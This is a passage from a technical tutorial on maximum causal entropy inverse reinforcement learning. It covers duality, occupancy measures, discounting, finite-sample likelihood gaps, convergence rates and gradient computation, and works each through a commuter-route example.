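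H(π) + θ·μ(π) = J*(θ) − E_π[Σ KL(π_t(·|s_t) ‖ π_θ(·|s_t))].

This is the sequential version of the identity H(p) + θ·μ(p) = log Z(θ) − KL(p‖p_θ). It replaces the single divergence between two distributions over trajectories with a divergence at each decision, averaged over the states π visits. Divergences are never negative, so no policy achieves a value above J*(θ), and π_θ attains it.

For a policy that matches the features, the left side is H(π) + θ·φ̃, so g(θ) is again an upper bound on the entropy, and the gap is the accumulated divergence. The bound is 1.008 at θ = 0, 0.672 at θ = 1 and 0.726 at θ = 2. It is tightest at θ = 1.272, where it equals 0.659, the causal entropy of the soft-optimal policy for that θ.

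The second consequence is that minimising the dual objective maximises the expected action log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices, provided φ̃ equals the demonstrator's true feature expectation. To see this, let π be the demonstrator's own policy in the line before the entropy was introduced. The expected log-likelihood is then θ·μ(E) − J*(θ), which equals −g(θ) under that condition on φ̃. This equality need not hold for a finite record of those choices.

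The dual objective g is convex for the same reason as in the trajectory problem. For a fixed policy π, H(π) + θ·μ(π) is affine in θ, so J*(θ) is a maximum of affine functions and therefore convex. Subtracting a linear term from J* to get g preserves convexity. This holds for any transitions and however the entropy depends on the policy, so g would be convex even if the primal problem were not.

### A non-convex problem with no duality gap

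Gleave and Toyer say that the primal problem is "not convex in general", but they still apply the standard method for convex problems. Their caution is justified because the expected features of a sequential policy involve products of action probabilities. In the commute, the mean m(1 + 0.8c) contains the product of m and c, so the matching constraint is a curve in m and c rather than a straight line.

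Here are two policies that match the mean of 1.5. Under the first, every driver heads for the motorway and takes C with probability 0.625 when it is open. Under the second, drivers head for the motorway with probability 0.833 and always take C when it is open. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives m = 0.917 and c = 0.8125, which raises the mean to 1.51, so the set of matching policies is not convex. In general, a problem with a non-convex feasible set can have a dual minimum strictly above its primal maximum, and we can then learn little about the primal from the dual solution.

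The difficulty comes from the choice of variables. The occupancy measure, d_t(s, a), is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. A list of non-negative numbers d_t(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the flow constraints:

Σ d_0(s, a) = the probability of starting in s, and

Σ d_{t+1}(s′, a′) = Σ P(s′|s, a) d_t(s, a).

The sums on the left sides are over the actions available in a state, and the sum on the right side of the second line is over all states and actions at step t. The second line requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. Dividing d_t(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy. The flow constraints are linear in d because the transition probabilities are known constants. The matching constraint, Σ d_t(s, a) φ(s, a) = φ̃, is also linear in d because it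 no longer contains the products.

In these variables, the causal entropy is

H = −Σ d_t(s, a) log(d_t(s, a)/d_t(s)), where d_t(s) = Σ d_t(s, a).

The entropy is concave in the occupancy measure d. Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin before setting off, follows one policy on heads and another on tails, and never switches. The resulting occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures. Someone who knows the driver's current state but not the result of the toss is at least as uncertain about the next action as someone who knows both. The entropy of the averaged measure is therefore at least the average of the two entropies. The same argument with a biased coin covers every other weighting, so the entropy is concave. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm mixes its policies in the same way.

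The two kinds of averaging give different results for the commute:

| Policy | Heads for motorway | Takes C when open | Mean stretches | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.625 | 1.50 | 0.529 |
| Second | 0.833 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.451 |
| Average of action probabilities | 0.917 | 0.813 | 1.51 | 0.641 |
| Average of occupancy measures | 0.917 | 0.795 | 1.50 | 0.658 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.923 | 0.781 | 1.50 | 0.659 |

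Averaging occupancy measures gives a smaller share of C than averaging action probabilities, because drivers under the first policy reach the junction more often and so count for more there.

The primal problem therefore maximises a concave function subject to linear constraints, so it is convex and has no duality gap. The original version has no gap either. Every policy has an occupancy measure with the same features and entropy, and every admissible occupancy measure comes from a policy, so both versions have the same primal maximum and the same dual function. The gap depends only on these two, so it is the same in both versions.

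For finite sets of states and actions and a finite horizon, the duality gap is zero whenever some policy matches the features, so that φ̃ lies in the achievable set. This follows from Sion's minimax theorem, which lets us swap the maximum over d and the minimum over θ because the Lagrangian is continuous, concave in d and affine (therefore convex) in θ, and the flow constraints restrict d to a closed, bounded, convex set. If we minimise over θ first, we get the entropy when the features match and minus infinity when they don't, so the maximum over d is the highest entropy of a matching policy. If we maximise over d first, we get g(θ), whose lowest value is the dual optimum. The theorem shows that these two values are equal.

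The theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite θ reaches this value. A finite θ does so if and only if some matching policy gives every available action a positive probability in every reachable state. The condition is sufficient by a standard result on convex problems with linear constraints. It is necessary because the slope of g is zero at a finite minimum, so the soft-optimal policy there matches the features, and that policy gives every available action a positive probability. In the commute, a mean of 1.5 satisfies the condition. A mean of 1.8 doesn't, because it requires heading for the motorway every day and always taking C when it is open. In that case, g approaches 0, the entropy of that policy, as θ grows without limit, but never reaches it.

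### Discounting an infinite horizon

Gleave and Toyer report that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's 2010 paper goes beyond Markov decision processes by letting the next state depend on the whole history and letting features describe whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer's own derivation assumes a Markov decision process with a finite horizon and a policy that can change from step to step. J*(θ) is then finite for every θ because it is a sum of finitely many bounded rewards and entropies.

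Many tasks have no natural last step. The usual remedy is to multiply both the features and the entropy at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Gleave and Toyer explain that the discount must apply to the entropy as well, to be consistent with the discounted reward and to keep the sum finite. The recursion changes in one place, where γ multiplies the expected next soft value:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

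The time index drops out because the remaining decision problem from a given state is the same at every step, so the soft-optimal policy is also the same at every step.

There is no last step to work backwards from, so the soft values must satisfy all the equations at once. Discounting guarantees exactly one solution. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state, the resulting values of Q differ by at most γd, and so do their log-sum-exps. Each round of the recursion therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, and repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting guess. J* is also finite. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and each state has at most n actions, J* can't exceed (R + log n)/(1 − γ).

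*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* states in Theorem 1 that, for this setting and a linear reward, maximising the expected discounted action log-likelihood is the Lagrangian dual of maximising the discounted causal entropy, and that the two optimal values are equal. The paper presents the result as new for inverse reinforcement learning, and mentions an earlier finite-horizon theorem relating maximum likelihood to causal entropy in a different setting.

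The theorem and its proof need two small fixes. The theorem as printed equates the log-likelihood with the entropy, which can't be right in general because a log-likelihood is never positive and an entropy is never negative. The equations in the proof show that one is the negative of the other. The proof also derives the dual and identifies it with the likelihood, but it doesn't separately show that the duality gap is zero. For finite sets of states and actions, the occupancy-measure argument proves this. The occupancy measure of a state and action becomes the sum over t of γ^t times the probability of that pair at step t. The flow constraints gain a factor of γ but stay linear, and the total is 1/(1 − γ), so the set of measures is still closed and bounded.

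In the journal version of that work, Zeng and colleagues extend the theorem to features averaged over a finite dataset. The dual is then J*(θ) minus θ times the dataset's average features, with J* computed from the known transitions. They call the negative of this dual a surrogate for the likelihood, and obtain the surrogate's concavity in θ as a corollary of the duality. They also assume that rewards lie between zero and a fixed constant for every θ, which a linear reward can satisfy only if the weights are restricted. The duality doesn't need this assumption, because it requires J*(θ) to be finite only at each θ separately, which is always true when γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions.

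Without discounting, J* can be infinite. Suppose the junction with two loops, each with a reward of −0.5 per lap, also has an exit with a reward of 0. A driver who keeps circling loses 0.5 in reward per lap but adds up to log 2, or 0.69, in entropy by choosing between the loops at random. That is a net gain of 0.19 per lap, so the driver does best never to leave. The recursion then requires e^V = 1 + 2e^(−0.5) × e^V, or e^V = 1 + 1.21e^V, which has no solution because e^V must be positive. At a reward of −1 per lap, the entropy no longer makes up for the lost reward, and the soft value is 1.33.

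The lap reward is a weight times a feature, so J* is finite for some values of θ and infinite for others. In this example it is finite only if the reward per lap is below −log 2, so a search for θ has to stay in that region. A discount factor of 0.9 removes the problem. The soft value is then 2.66 at a reward of −0.5 per lap, where it would be infinite without discounting. However, a discounted model gives less weight to matching what the demonstrator does late in a trajectory.

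### Long-run averages in a population

Another way to handle an endless horizon is to use the average value instead of the total. If the two loops had no exit, the total soft value would be infinite, but the average per lap would be log 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove a duality theorem for such averages in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone else over the states, as drivers respond to traffic. In the stationary version, that distribution doesn't change over time.

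Using long-run averages instead of discounting requires an extra assumption. Alkır and colleagues assume that every policy produces an ergodic process, which means that the long-run frequency of each state exists and doesn't depend on where the agent started. The junction with an exit to the office violates this assumption, because a driver who always circles stays forever wherever he starts, whether at the junction or at the office. The theorem therefore doesn't cover tasks that end at a goal unless the process restarts afterwards. It also assumes that the demonstrator's long-run state distribution and feature averages are known.

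Their primal problem has one more constraint than ordinary feature matching, because the policy must also keep the population's state distribution the same as under the demonstrator. This makes concavity easier to prove. The denominator d(s) inside the logarithm of the causal entropy becomes a known constant, so the objective is the ordinary entropy of the occupancy measure plus a linear term. This proof doesn't work for ordinary feature matching, where different policies can visit the states with different frequencies, so the coin-toss argument is necessary there.

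Alkır and colleagues then swap the maximum and minimum by Sion's theorem and solve the inner problem in closed form. The resulting dual has three groups of multipliers: α for the features, one multiplier for the frequency of each state, and β for the flow constraints. The solution chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) proportional to exp(α·φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) β(s′)).

Here β(s′) appears where the soft value of the next state would. But β doesn't have to satisfy a log-sum-exp recursion, because the separate multipliers for state frequencies account for any deviation from it. Evaluating the dual objective therefore takes one sum over states and actions and no planning, but the search runs over two extra numbers for each state as well as the feature weights.

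The extra constraint also changes what the weights mean. Matching the frequency of every state is the same as adding an indicator feature for each state, so the recovered policy is soft-optimal for α·φ plus a separate reward for being in each state, and generally not for α·φ alone.

As in the finite-horizon case, Sion's theorem guarantees that the two optimal values are equal, but not that finite multipliers attain them. Alkır and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on the features and transitions, their dual is strongly convex on every closed and bounded region once they remove the redundant constants from the multipliers. This rules out more than one minimum, but it doesn't show that one exists. For example, the dual for ten drivers who all take C is also strongly convex on every such region but has no minimum.

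For a richer class of rewards, Alkır and colleagues return to the soft value recursion, where averaging causes another difficulty. Without a discount factor, adding a constant to every soft value adds the same constant to both sides of the recursion. The solution is therefore unique only up to a constant, and repeating the recursion is not guaranteed to shrink errors. They restore the shrinking by subtracting a part of the transition probabilities that all states and actions share. For example, if every action in every state leads to the same state with probability at least 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from that probability leaves transition probabilities that sum to 0.9, which act like a discount factor of 0.9.

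## With finitely many demonstrations, is the dual still the log-likelihood?

With deterministic transitions, the dual is still the log-likelihood, however few demonstrations there are. With random transitions, the two match only in expectation, because outcome frequencies in a finite sample can differ from their true probabilities. If accidents close route C on one morning in five, ten recorded mornings might include no closures or four. The dual objective combines J*(θ), which depends on the true closure rate, with average features from the recorded mornings, which depend on the closures that occurred. The action log-likelihood depends on what each driver chose, given the roads open at the time.

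Gleave and Toyer point out this gap in their proof that maximising the likelihood minimises the dual. One step replaces the expected soft value of the next state with the soft value of the next state observed in the data. They note that this step fails for a finite sample but is a reasonable approximation for a large one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact difference and examine how it affects the estimates.

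### The return decomposition

The soft-optimal policy gives an action the log-probability Q − V. With Q written out, this is

log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = θ·φ(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})] − V_t(s_t),

where the expectation is over next states, given s_t and a_t. On average, the soft values cancel from step to step and leave only the one at the start. Along a single recorded trajectory τ, each line adds an expected soft value, but the following line subtracts the soft value of the state actually reached, so every cancellation leaves a remainder:

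δ_{t+1} = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})].

A random starting state adds one more, δ_0 = V_0(s_0) − J*(θ). The sum is then

−Σ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = J*(θ) − θ·φ(τ) + Σ δ_t.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the return decomposition. The last sum is the transition-noise term. It is positive when the environment delivered better states than the agent could have expected, and negative when it delivered worse ones. Averaging over all recorded trajectories gives

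negative mean log-likelihood = g(θ) + mean transition noise.

The surrogate for the likelihood that Zeng and colleagues use leaves the noise out.

Each δ has mean zero given the preceding state and action, because it is a quantity minus its own expectation. This is true whatever policy the demonstrator follows, so the dual objective and the negative log-likelihood have the same expected value at every θ. The δs at different steps are also uncorrelated, and the noise averaged over n independent trajectories typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But for any given set of demonstrations, the noise varies with θ, so it can change which θ minimizes the dual objective as well as the minimum value.

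If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, every δ is zero and the two objectives are identical. If only the starting state is random, computing J* from the recorded starting states instead of their true distribution makes the objectives identical again.

The noise also disappears when the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that some policy gives it. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in the last step, so the soft value there is log 1 = 0. By backward induction, every earlier soft value is zero too. Since all states have the same soft value, it doesn't matter which one comes next. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to show that behavioural cloning, which fits action probabilities directly to the data, is equivalent to minimising the dual over rewards of this form. In general, these rewards are not linear in a few fixed features.

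### Ten drivers on ten mornings

Suppose the ten drivers travel on ten separate mornings, each with a one-in-five chance of an accident on route C. As before, one takes A, three take B and six take C, so nine drivers reach the second junction. Let k be the number of them who find C closed. They all have to take B, so k is at most 3.

The soft value at the junction is higher by log(1 + e^θ) when C is open. An open morning therefore adds 0.2 × log(1 + e^θ) to the noise, and a closed one subtracts 0.8 × log(1 + e^θ). Over the nine drivers the total is (1.8 − k) × log(1 + e^θ), so

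negative mean log-likelihood = g(θ) + (1.8 − k) × log(1 + e^θ)/10.

The 1.8 is the number of closures to expect in nine mornings. The dual objective is the same for every k because the mean is 1.5 in all four cases, but the likelihood is not:

| Drivers who found C closed | Mean noise at θ = 1.272 | θ from the dual | θ from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
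| 2 | −0.03 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| 3 | −0.18 | 1.27 | 1.65 |

If no one found C closed, three drivers chose not to take the motorway even though it was open, which suggests a modest preference for it. If three found it closed, every driver who could take C did so, and the preference looks much stronger. The dual estimate is the same in both cases because it is computed as if closures had occurred at exactly their long-run rate, which is nearly true when k is 2.

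If drivers follow the soft-optimal policy at θ = 1.272, the standard deviation of the mean noise is about 0.18 with ten drivers and 0.018 with a thousand. The dual objective's minimum value is 0.659, so the approximation is poor for ten drivers and good for a thousand.

### Discounting needs a different likelihood

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the soft values no longer cancel even if nothing is random, because each step's log-probability adds only γ times the next soft value, while the following step's subtracts all of it. Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by weighting the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. The weighted sum, Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t), is the logarithm of what they call the discounted likelihood, apart from terms that don't depend on θ. The return decomposition then holds with discounted features and each δ_t multiplied by γ^t.

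The discounted likelihood is not a probability distribution over trajectories, because discounting raises the probabilities of later actions to powers below 1, which increases them. At γ = 0.9, two actions that each have probability 0.5 one step into the trajectory get 0.536 each, for a total of 1.07. Discounting also gives later choices less weight as evidence, although a driver's last turn may reveal as much about his preferences as his first.

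We can still maximise the ordinary likelihood when the demonstrator discounts, but it is no longer the dual. In the two-junction commute without accidents, with the motorway stretches counted at the second decision and γ = 0.9, maximising the discounted likelihood for the ten drivers gives θ = 0.914, while maximising the ordinary likelihood gives 0.904.

### Feature advantages

The two objectives also use each demonstration differently, as their slopes show. The slope of the dual objective is the model's feature expectation minus the empirical one, so only the total features of a trajectory matter. The gradient of the action log-likelihood is instead a sum over the recorded decisions:

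∇ Σ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = Σ [Q^φ_t(s_t, a_t) − V^φ_t(s_t)].

Here Q^φ_t(s, a) is the expected total of the features from step t onward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π_θ afterwards, and V^φ_t(s) is the average of Q^φ_t(s, a) over the actions that π_θ would choose in s. The difference Q^φ_t(s, a) − V^φ_t(s) is the feature advantage of the action. The formula comes from differentiating the recursion for V and Q with respect to θ. The gradient of a log-sum-exp is the softmax-weighted average of the gradients of its terms, so the differentiated recursion adds up expected features instead of rewards and entropy.

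At θ = 1.272 in the commute with accidents, one driver of each kind contributes the following to the slope of each objective (with the sign of the dual's reversed, so that a positive number favours a higher θ in both columns):

| Driver | Stretches minus the expected 1.5 | Sum of feature advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | −1.5 | −1.50 |
| Takes B although C is open | −0.5 | −0.66 |
| Takes B because C is closed | −0.5 | 0.12 |
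| Takes C | 0.5 | 0.34 |

A driver who meets a closure on the motorway counts against it in the dual, because he drove only one stretch. In the likelihood, he counts slightly in the motorway's favour because he chose to head for it, and the step at the junction contributes nothing because he had no choice there.

If transitions were deterministic, the feature advantages along a trajectory would add up to its total features minus the model's feature expectation, and the two columns would be the same.

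### The likelihood need not be quasiconvex

Using the choices more carefully can make the objective non-convex. The dual is convex for any set of demonstrations, but the transition-noise term added to it is a difference between soft values. Each soft value is convex in θ, but a difference of convex functions may not be convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to prove that this happens. It has two states, x and y, two actions, a and b, and two steps. The agent starts in x. At the first step, a always leads to y, b leads to x or y with equal probability, and neither action gives a reward. At the second step, a gives a reward of θx in state x and θy in state y, while b gives none. In the only demonstration, the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a.

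The soft values at the second step are V(x) = log(1 + e^θx) and V(y) = log(1 + e^θy). At the first step, a is worth V(y) and b is worth the average of V(x) and V(y). The noise is therefore V(y) minus that average, or (V(y) − V(x))/2, and the negative log-likelihood of the two recorded actions is

log(1 + e^((V(y) − V(x))/2)) + log(1 + e^(−θy)).

Computing this at two pairs of weights and at the point halfway between them gives:

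| (θx, θy) | V(x) | V(y) | Dual objective | Noise | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 2.127 | 4.018 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.018 | 2.127 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.313 | 3.049 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |

Quasiconvexity is weaker than convexity, requiring only that the function be no higher at the midpoint than at the higher of the two ends. The negative log-likelihood is not even quasiconvex, since its midpoint value of 1.643 is greater than both end values, 1.292 and 1.480. The dual objective meets the stricter convexity condition at the midpoint, where its value of 0.275 is below the average of its end values, 0.346 and 0.426.

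Improving the two objectives even requires moving θx in opposite directions. Lowering θx improves the dual because the agent never collected the reward in x, while the model assigns this a positive probability. But the agent also gave up a guaranteed arrival in y for a 50% chance of reaching x, which suggests that x is worth something, so raising θx improves the likelihood. At (2, 4), the dual objective rises with θx at a rate of 0.12, while the negative log-likelihood falls at a rate of 0.32.

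The example rules out a general guarantee based on convexity or quasiconvexity. It has no local minimum in which a search could get stuck, because raising θx always lowers the negative log-likelihood, so the slope is never zero. Many problems may still be well behaved. In the accident commute, which has a single weight, the negative log-likelihood is convex for all four values of k. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude only that it is unclear whether the likelihood can be maximised efficiently in general when transitions are random.

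### How fast the estimates improve

Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weights θ*. With one feature, let Δ be the error in the recorded average, so that φ̃ equals the true feature expectation plus Δ. This error adds a linear term to the dual, which leaves its curvature H unchanged and moves the minimum by about Δ/H. The expected dual objective is higher at the new minimum than at θ* by about Δ²/(2H). The average of Δ² over possible records is the variance of a trajectory's total features divided by n, so the average excess is of order 1/n. With the temperature at 1, the excess equals the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the fitted one.

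An argument that ignores curvature gives a weaker bound. The excess is at most the shift in θ times Δ, and if we know only that θ lies in some bounded region, this bound is proportional to Δ, which is of order 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had this slower rate and grew with the square of the horizon. The faster rate applies to squared errors and divergences, but the error in θ is still of order 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories.

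The theorem makes the argument rigorous when there are many features. It assumes a finite horizon, known transitions, independent trajectories, and a linear reward with bounded features and weights. The curvature must also be positive in every direction at θ*, which fails if two different weight vectors produce the same behaviour. The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state often or to be soft-optimal. If the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal, θ* is just the best fit in expectation.

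When n is large enough, the theorem bounds the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is a constant times

d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²),

where B limits the size of a trajectory's total features and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The effective dimension d* compares the variance of the features with the curvature, and with one feature it is the ratio of the two. The main technical step shows that the third derivative of the dual is at most a constant times the second. The curvature then changes gradually, and its value at θ* controls what happens nearby.

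Random transitions make d* larger, because the variance of a trajectory's total features comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from the environment. For a soft-optimal demonstrator at a temperature of 1, the choices contribute exactly d to d*, where d is the number of weights, and the environment adds to that. For the maximum likelihood estimate, the corresponding number is d whether or not transitions are random.

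In the commute with accidents at θ = 1.272, the number of motorway stretches has a variance of 0.404, with 0.313 from choices and 0.090 from accidents. The curvature is also 0.313, so d* is 1.29 for the dual and 1 for the likelihood. In large samples, estimating θ with the dual therefore takes about 29% more drivers for the same precision. With a thousand drivers, the standard error of θ is about 0.064 with the dual and 0.056 with the likelihood.

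This is a modest loss, and the formal guarantee is much looser than these standard errors. With the constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof, about 1,200 drivers are enough for the bound to apply at 95% confidence with a single weight. They also prove a version without a minimum sample size, but its constants grow with the range of weights considered.

A bound of order d/n is also uninformative when there are many weights. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences in Google Maps with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. In that model, d is more than three times n.

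Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. For any estimator and any neighbourhood of weights, however small, some true θ in that neighbourhood leads to a scaled squared error of at least cd/n with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. When transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, d* equals d, so the dual's rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The bounds match only in rate, since the constant c in their proof is about 0.00014.

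With random transitions, the upper bound for the dual can exceed the lower bound by more than logarithmic factors. Maximum likelihood might close the gap. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the paper proves that its error in squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, shrinks at a rate of d/n up to a logarithmic factor. The result requires no minimum sample size or convexity, but it applies to the global maximum of the likelihood, which no known general method is guaranteed to find. The paper leaves open whether any estimator is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions, even with finitely many states and actions.

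### Economists maximise the likelihood itself

Economists have usually fitted dynamic discrete choice models, which predict the same behaviour as maximum causal entropy, by maximising the likelihood. Rawat and Rust explain that economists estimate these models mainly to predict what people would do under a different policy. For example, one team estimated Danish consumers' car preferences under high taxes on new cars, then computed the effect of lower taxes, with which Denmark had little experience. Such predictions depend entirely on the estimated preferences, so errors in those preferences matter even if the model reproduces current behaviour well.

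John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm (1987) runs one loop inside another. The inner loop repeats the soft value recursion for the current θ until the values converge. The outer loop adjusts θ to raise the likelihood of the observed choices. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that for a linear reward this algorithm and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning have the same gradient, and conclude that the methods are equivalent.

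Sanghvi and colleagues take expectations under the demonstrator's own distribution over trajectories, where the transition noise averages to zero. For a finite record with random transitions, the equivalence holds only approximately. With the ten drivers, Rust's algorithm could produce an estimate from 0.92 to 1.65, depending on the closures, while matching their average features always gives 1.27. Sanghvi and colleagues also leave discounting out of their main derivation and note that including it requires changes to the objective.

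The published procedure avoids the noise differently. It estimates the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state, then uses the known transitions to compute how often an agent with those probabilities would visit each state. In the commute with two closures, nine of ten drivers headed for the motorway, and six of the seven with a choice took C. An agent with these probabilities would average 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 × 6/7), or 1.517 stretches, instead of the recorded 1.5. Matching this corrected average is still a convex problem and brings the estimate close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

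Economists have a second shortcut, the conditional choice probability method, introduced by Hotz and Miller in 1993. It also starts by estimating the demonstrator's action probabilities, but uses them to approximate the soft values. The value of an action is then its reward plus the expected reward and entropy of following the estimated policy afterwards. The method chooses θ to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices under a softmax over these values. The estimated policy stays fixed while θ changes, so if the reward is linear in θ, each value is linear in θ plus a constant. The log of the softmax is then concave in θ, so any local maximum of this approximate likelihood is also a global one, even when transitions are random.

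For the ten drivers, the four methods give these estimates of θ:

| Drivers who found C closed | Dual, recorded features | Dual, corrected features | Conditional choice probabilities | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm (2002) repeats the conditional choice probability method, each time replacing the estimated policy with the one that the latest θ implies. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, this usually takes fewer than ten rounds, and it converges to the solution of Rust's algorithm if the first estimate of the policy is close enough to the optimal one. With few states and many trajectories, solving a short series of concave problems can therefore give the maximum likelihood estimate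 without directly searching a function that may not be quasiconvex.

This only partly answers Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's question. A good first estimate of the policy requires many visits to every state that matters, while their guarantee for the dual does not. Convergence to the right solution in large samples also does not bound the error for a particular n.

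## Why is the gradient a difference of feature counts, and how is it computed?

Estimating the reward now comes down to minimising the dual objective, g(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̃, a convex function with one variable for each feature. Its gradient is

∇g(θ) = μ(π_θ) − φ̃,

the feature expectation of the soft-optimal policy minus the average features of the demonstrations. The second term is immediate because θ·φ̃ is linear. The first needs an argument, because changing θ also changes the policy, which affects both the expected reward and the entropy.

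### Two derivations

J*(θ) is the largest value of H(π) + θ·μ(π) that any policy π can reach, and π_θ is the policy that reaches it. If the weights change from θ to θ + d, keeping π_θ changes the value by d·μ(π_θ). Re-optimising can only help, so J* rises by at least this amount. If the weights then change back to θ and the agent keeps the new policy π_{θ+d}, the value falls by d·μ(π_{θ+d}), so J* can't have risen by more than that. As d shrinks, the new policy approaches the old one and the two bounds agree to first order, so the gradient of J* is μ(π_θ). This is the envelope theorem, which holds because the policy is already at a maximum and a small adjustment to it has no first-order effect on the value.

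On the three routes, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 raises J* by at least 0.1 × 1 = 0.100, because the old policy averages one motorway stretch, and by at most 0.1 × 1.067 = 0.107, because the new policy averages 1.067 stretches. The actual rise is 0.103.

The other derivation differentiates the soft-value recursion, as the formula for the feature advantages did:

∇V_t(s) = Σ π_θ(a|s) ∇Q_t(s, a), and

∇Q_t(s, a) = φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) ∇V_{t+1}(s′).

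These are the equations for the expected total of the features from step t onward under π_θ. In the commute with accidents at θ = 1.272, drivers at the second junction average 1.781 stretches when C is open, so the gradient of the soft value there is 1.781. When C is closed, the gradient is 1. Averaging over whether C is open gives 1.625 for the road towards the motorway. Drivers take that road with probability 0.923, so the gradient at home is 1.5. Gleave and Toyer use this derivation to show that the gradients of the expected log-likelihood and the dual differ only in sign.

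The recursion for ∇V needs a separate backward pass for each feature. Applying the chain rule from the start of the trajectory takes less computation. A small rise in V_t(s) raises J* in proportion to the probability of being in state s at step t, and a small rise in Q_t(s, a) raises it in proportion to the occupancy measure d_t(s, a). One forward pass gives all these probabilities, however many features there are, and multiplying them by the features gives the whole gradient.

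### Reading the sign

To lower g, we move θ against the gradient by adding a positive multiple of φ̃ − μ(π_θ). A feature's weight rises if the feature is rarer in the model's behaviour than in the demonstrations, and falls if it is more common. The updates stop when every difference is zero, which is the matching constraint of the primal problem.

The update for each feature depends on the current weights of all the others, so the sign of the gradient at one point in the search can differ from the sign of the final weight. For example, if the model has a second feature that equals 1 on route B and both weights start at zero, it gives B a probability of 0.333. This is slightly more than the observed 0.3, so the first update makes B's weight negative. As the weight on motorway stretches grows, the model shifts probability from B to route C, and B's probability falls below 0.3. B's weight then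 rises and ends at 0.203.

### Backward pass, forward pass, update

Each iteration solves one planning problem and then adjusts the weights. The numbers below are for the commute with accidents, starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 1.

1. **Backward pass.** Compute the soft values from the last step to the first. The junction is worth log 2 = 0.693 when C is open and 0 when it is closed, so the road towards the motorway is worth 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.555. The soft value at home is log(1 + e^0.555) = 1.008.
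2. **Policy.** Set each action probability to exp(Q − V). Drivers head for the motorway with probability 0.635, and take C half the time when it is open.
3. **Forward pass.** Start from the distribution of starting states and apply ρ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ ρ_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s′|s, a), where ρ_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. Drivers reach the junction with C open with probability 0.508 and with C closed with probability 0.127.
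4. **Feature sum.** Add up ρ_t(s) π_t(a|s) φ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. The mean is 0.508 × 1.5 + 0.127 × 1 = 0.889 stretches.
5. **Update.** Replace θ by θ + α(φ̃ − μ), where α is the step size. The new weight is 0 + (1.5 − 0.889) = 0.611. Return to the backward pass, and stop when the largest difference is below some tolerance.

If any state can follow any other, each pass covers every combination of state, action, next state and step, so an iteration takes time proportional to |S|²|A|T for |S| states, |A| actions and T steps. In most environments, far fewer transitions are possible. On a road network, each turn leads to only one road segment, so the time is proportional to the number of possible turns times the number of steps. If the features don't change over time, we can add up the visit probabilities over the steps before multiplying by the features, so the feature sum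 takes only |S||A| operations per feature.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, both passes repeat until their values converge. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial size takes about 130 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 1,400 at γ = 0.99. Starting from the soft values for the previous θ avoids many of these sweeps, because θ changes little between iterations.

The exponentials need some care. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic overflows at about e^710, and a trajectory of 400 steps with a reward of 2 per step has weight e^800. Snoswell and colleagues recommend working with logarithms and subtracting the largest term before exponentiating:

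log Σ exp(x_i) = c + log Σ exp(x_i − c), where c is the largest x_i.

Every exponent on the right is then zero or negative.

### Ten drivers, one weight

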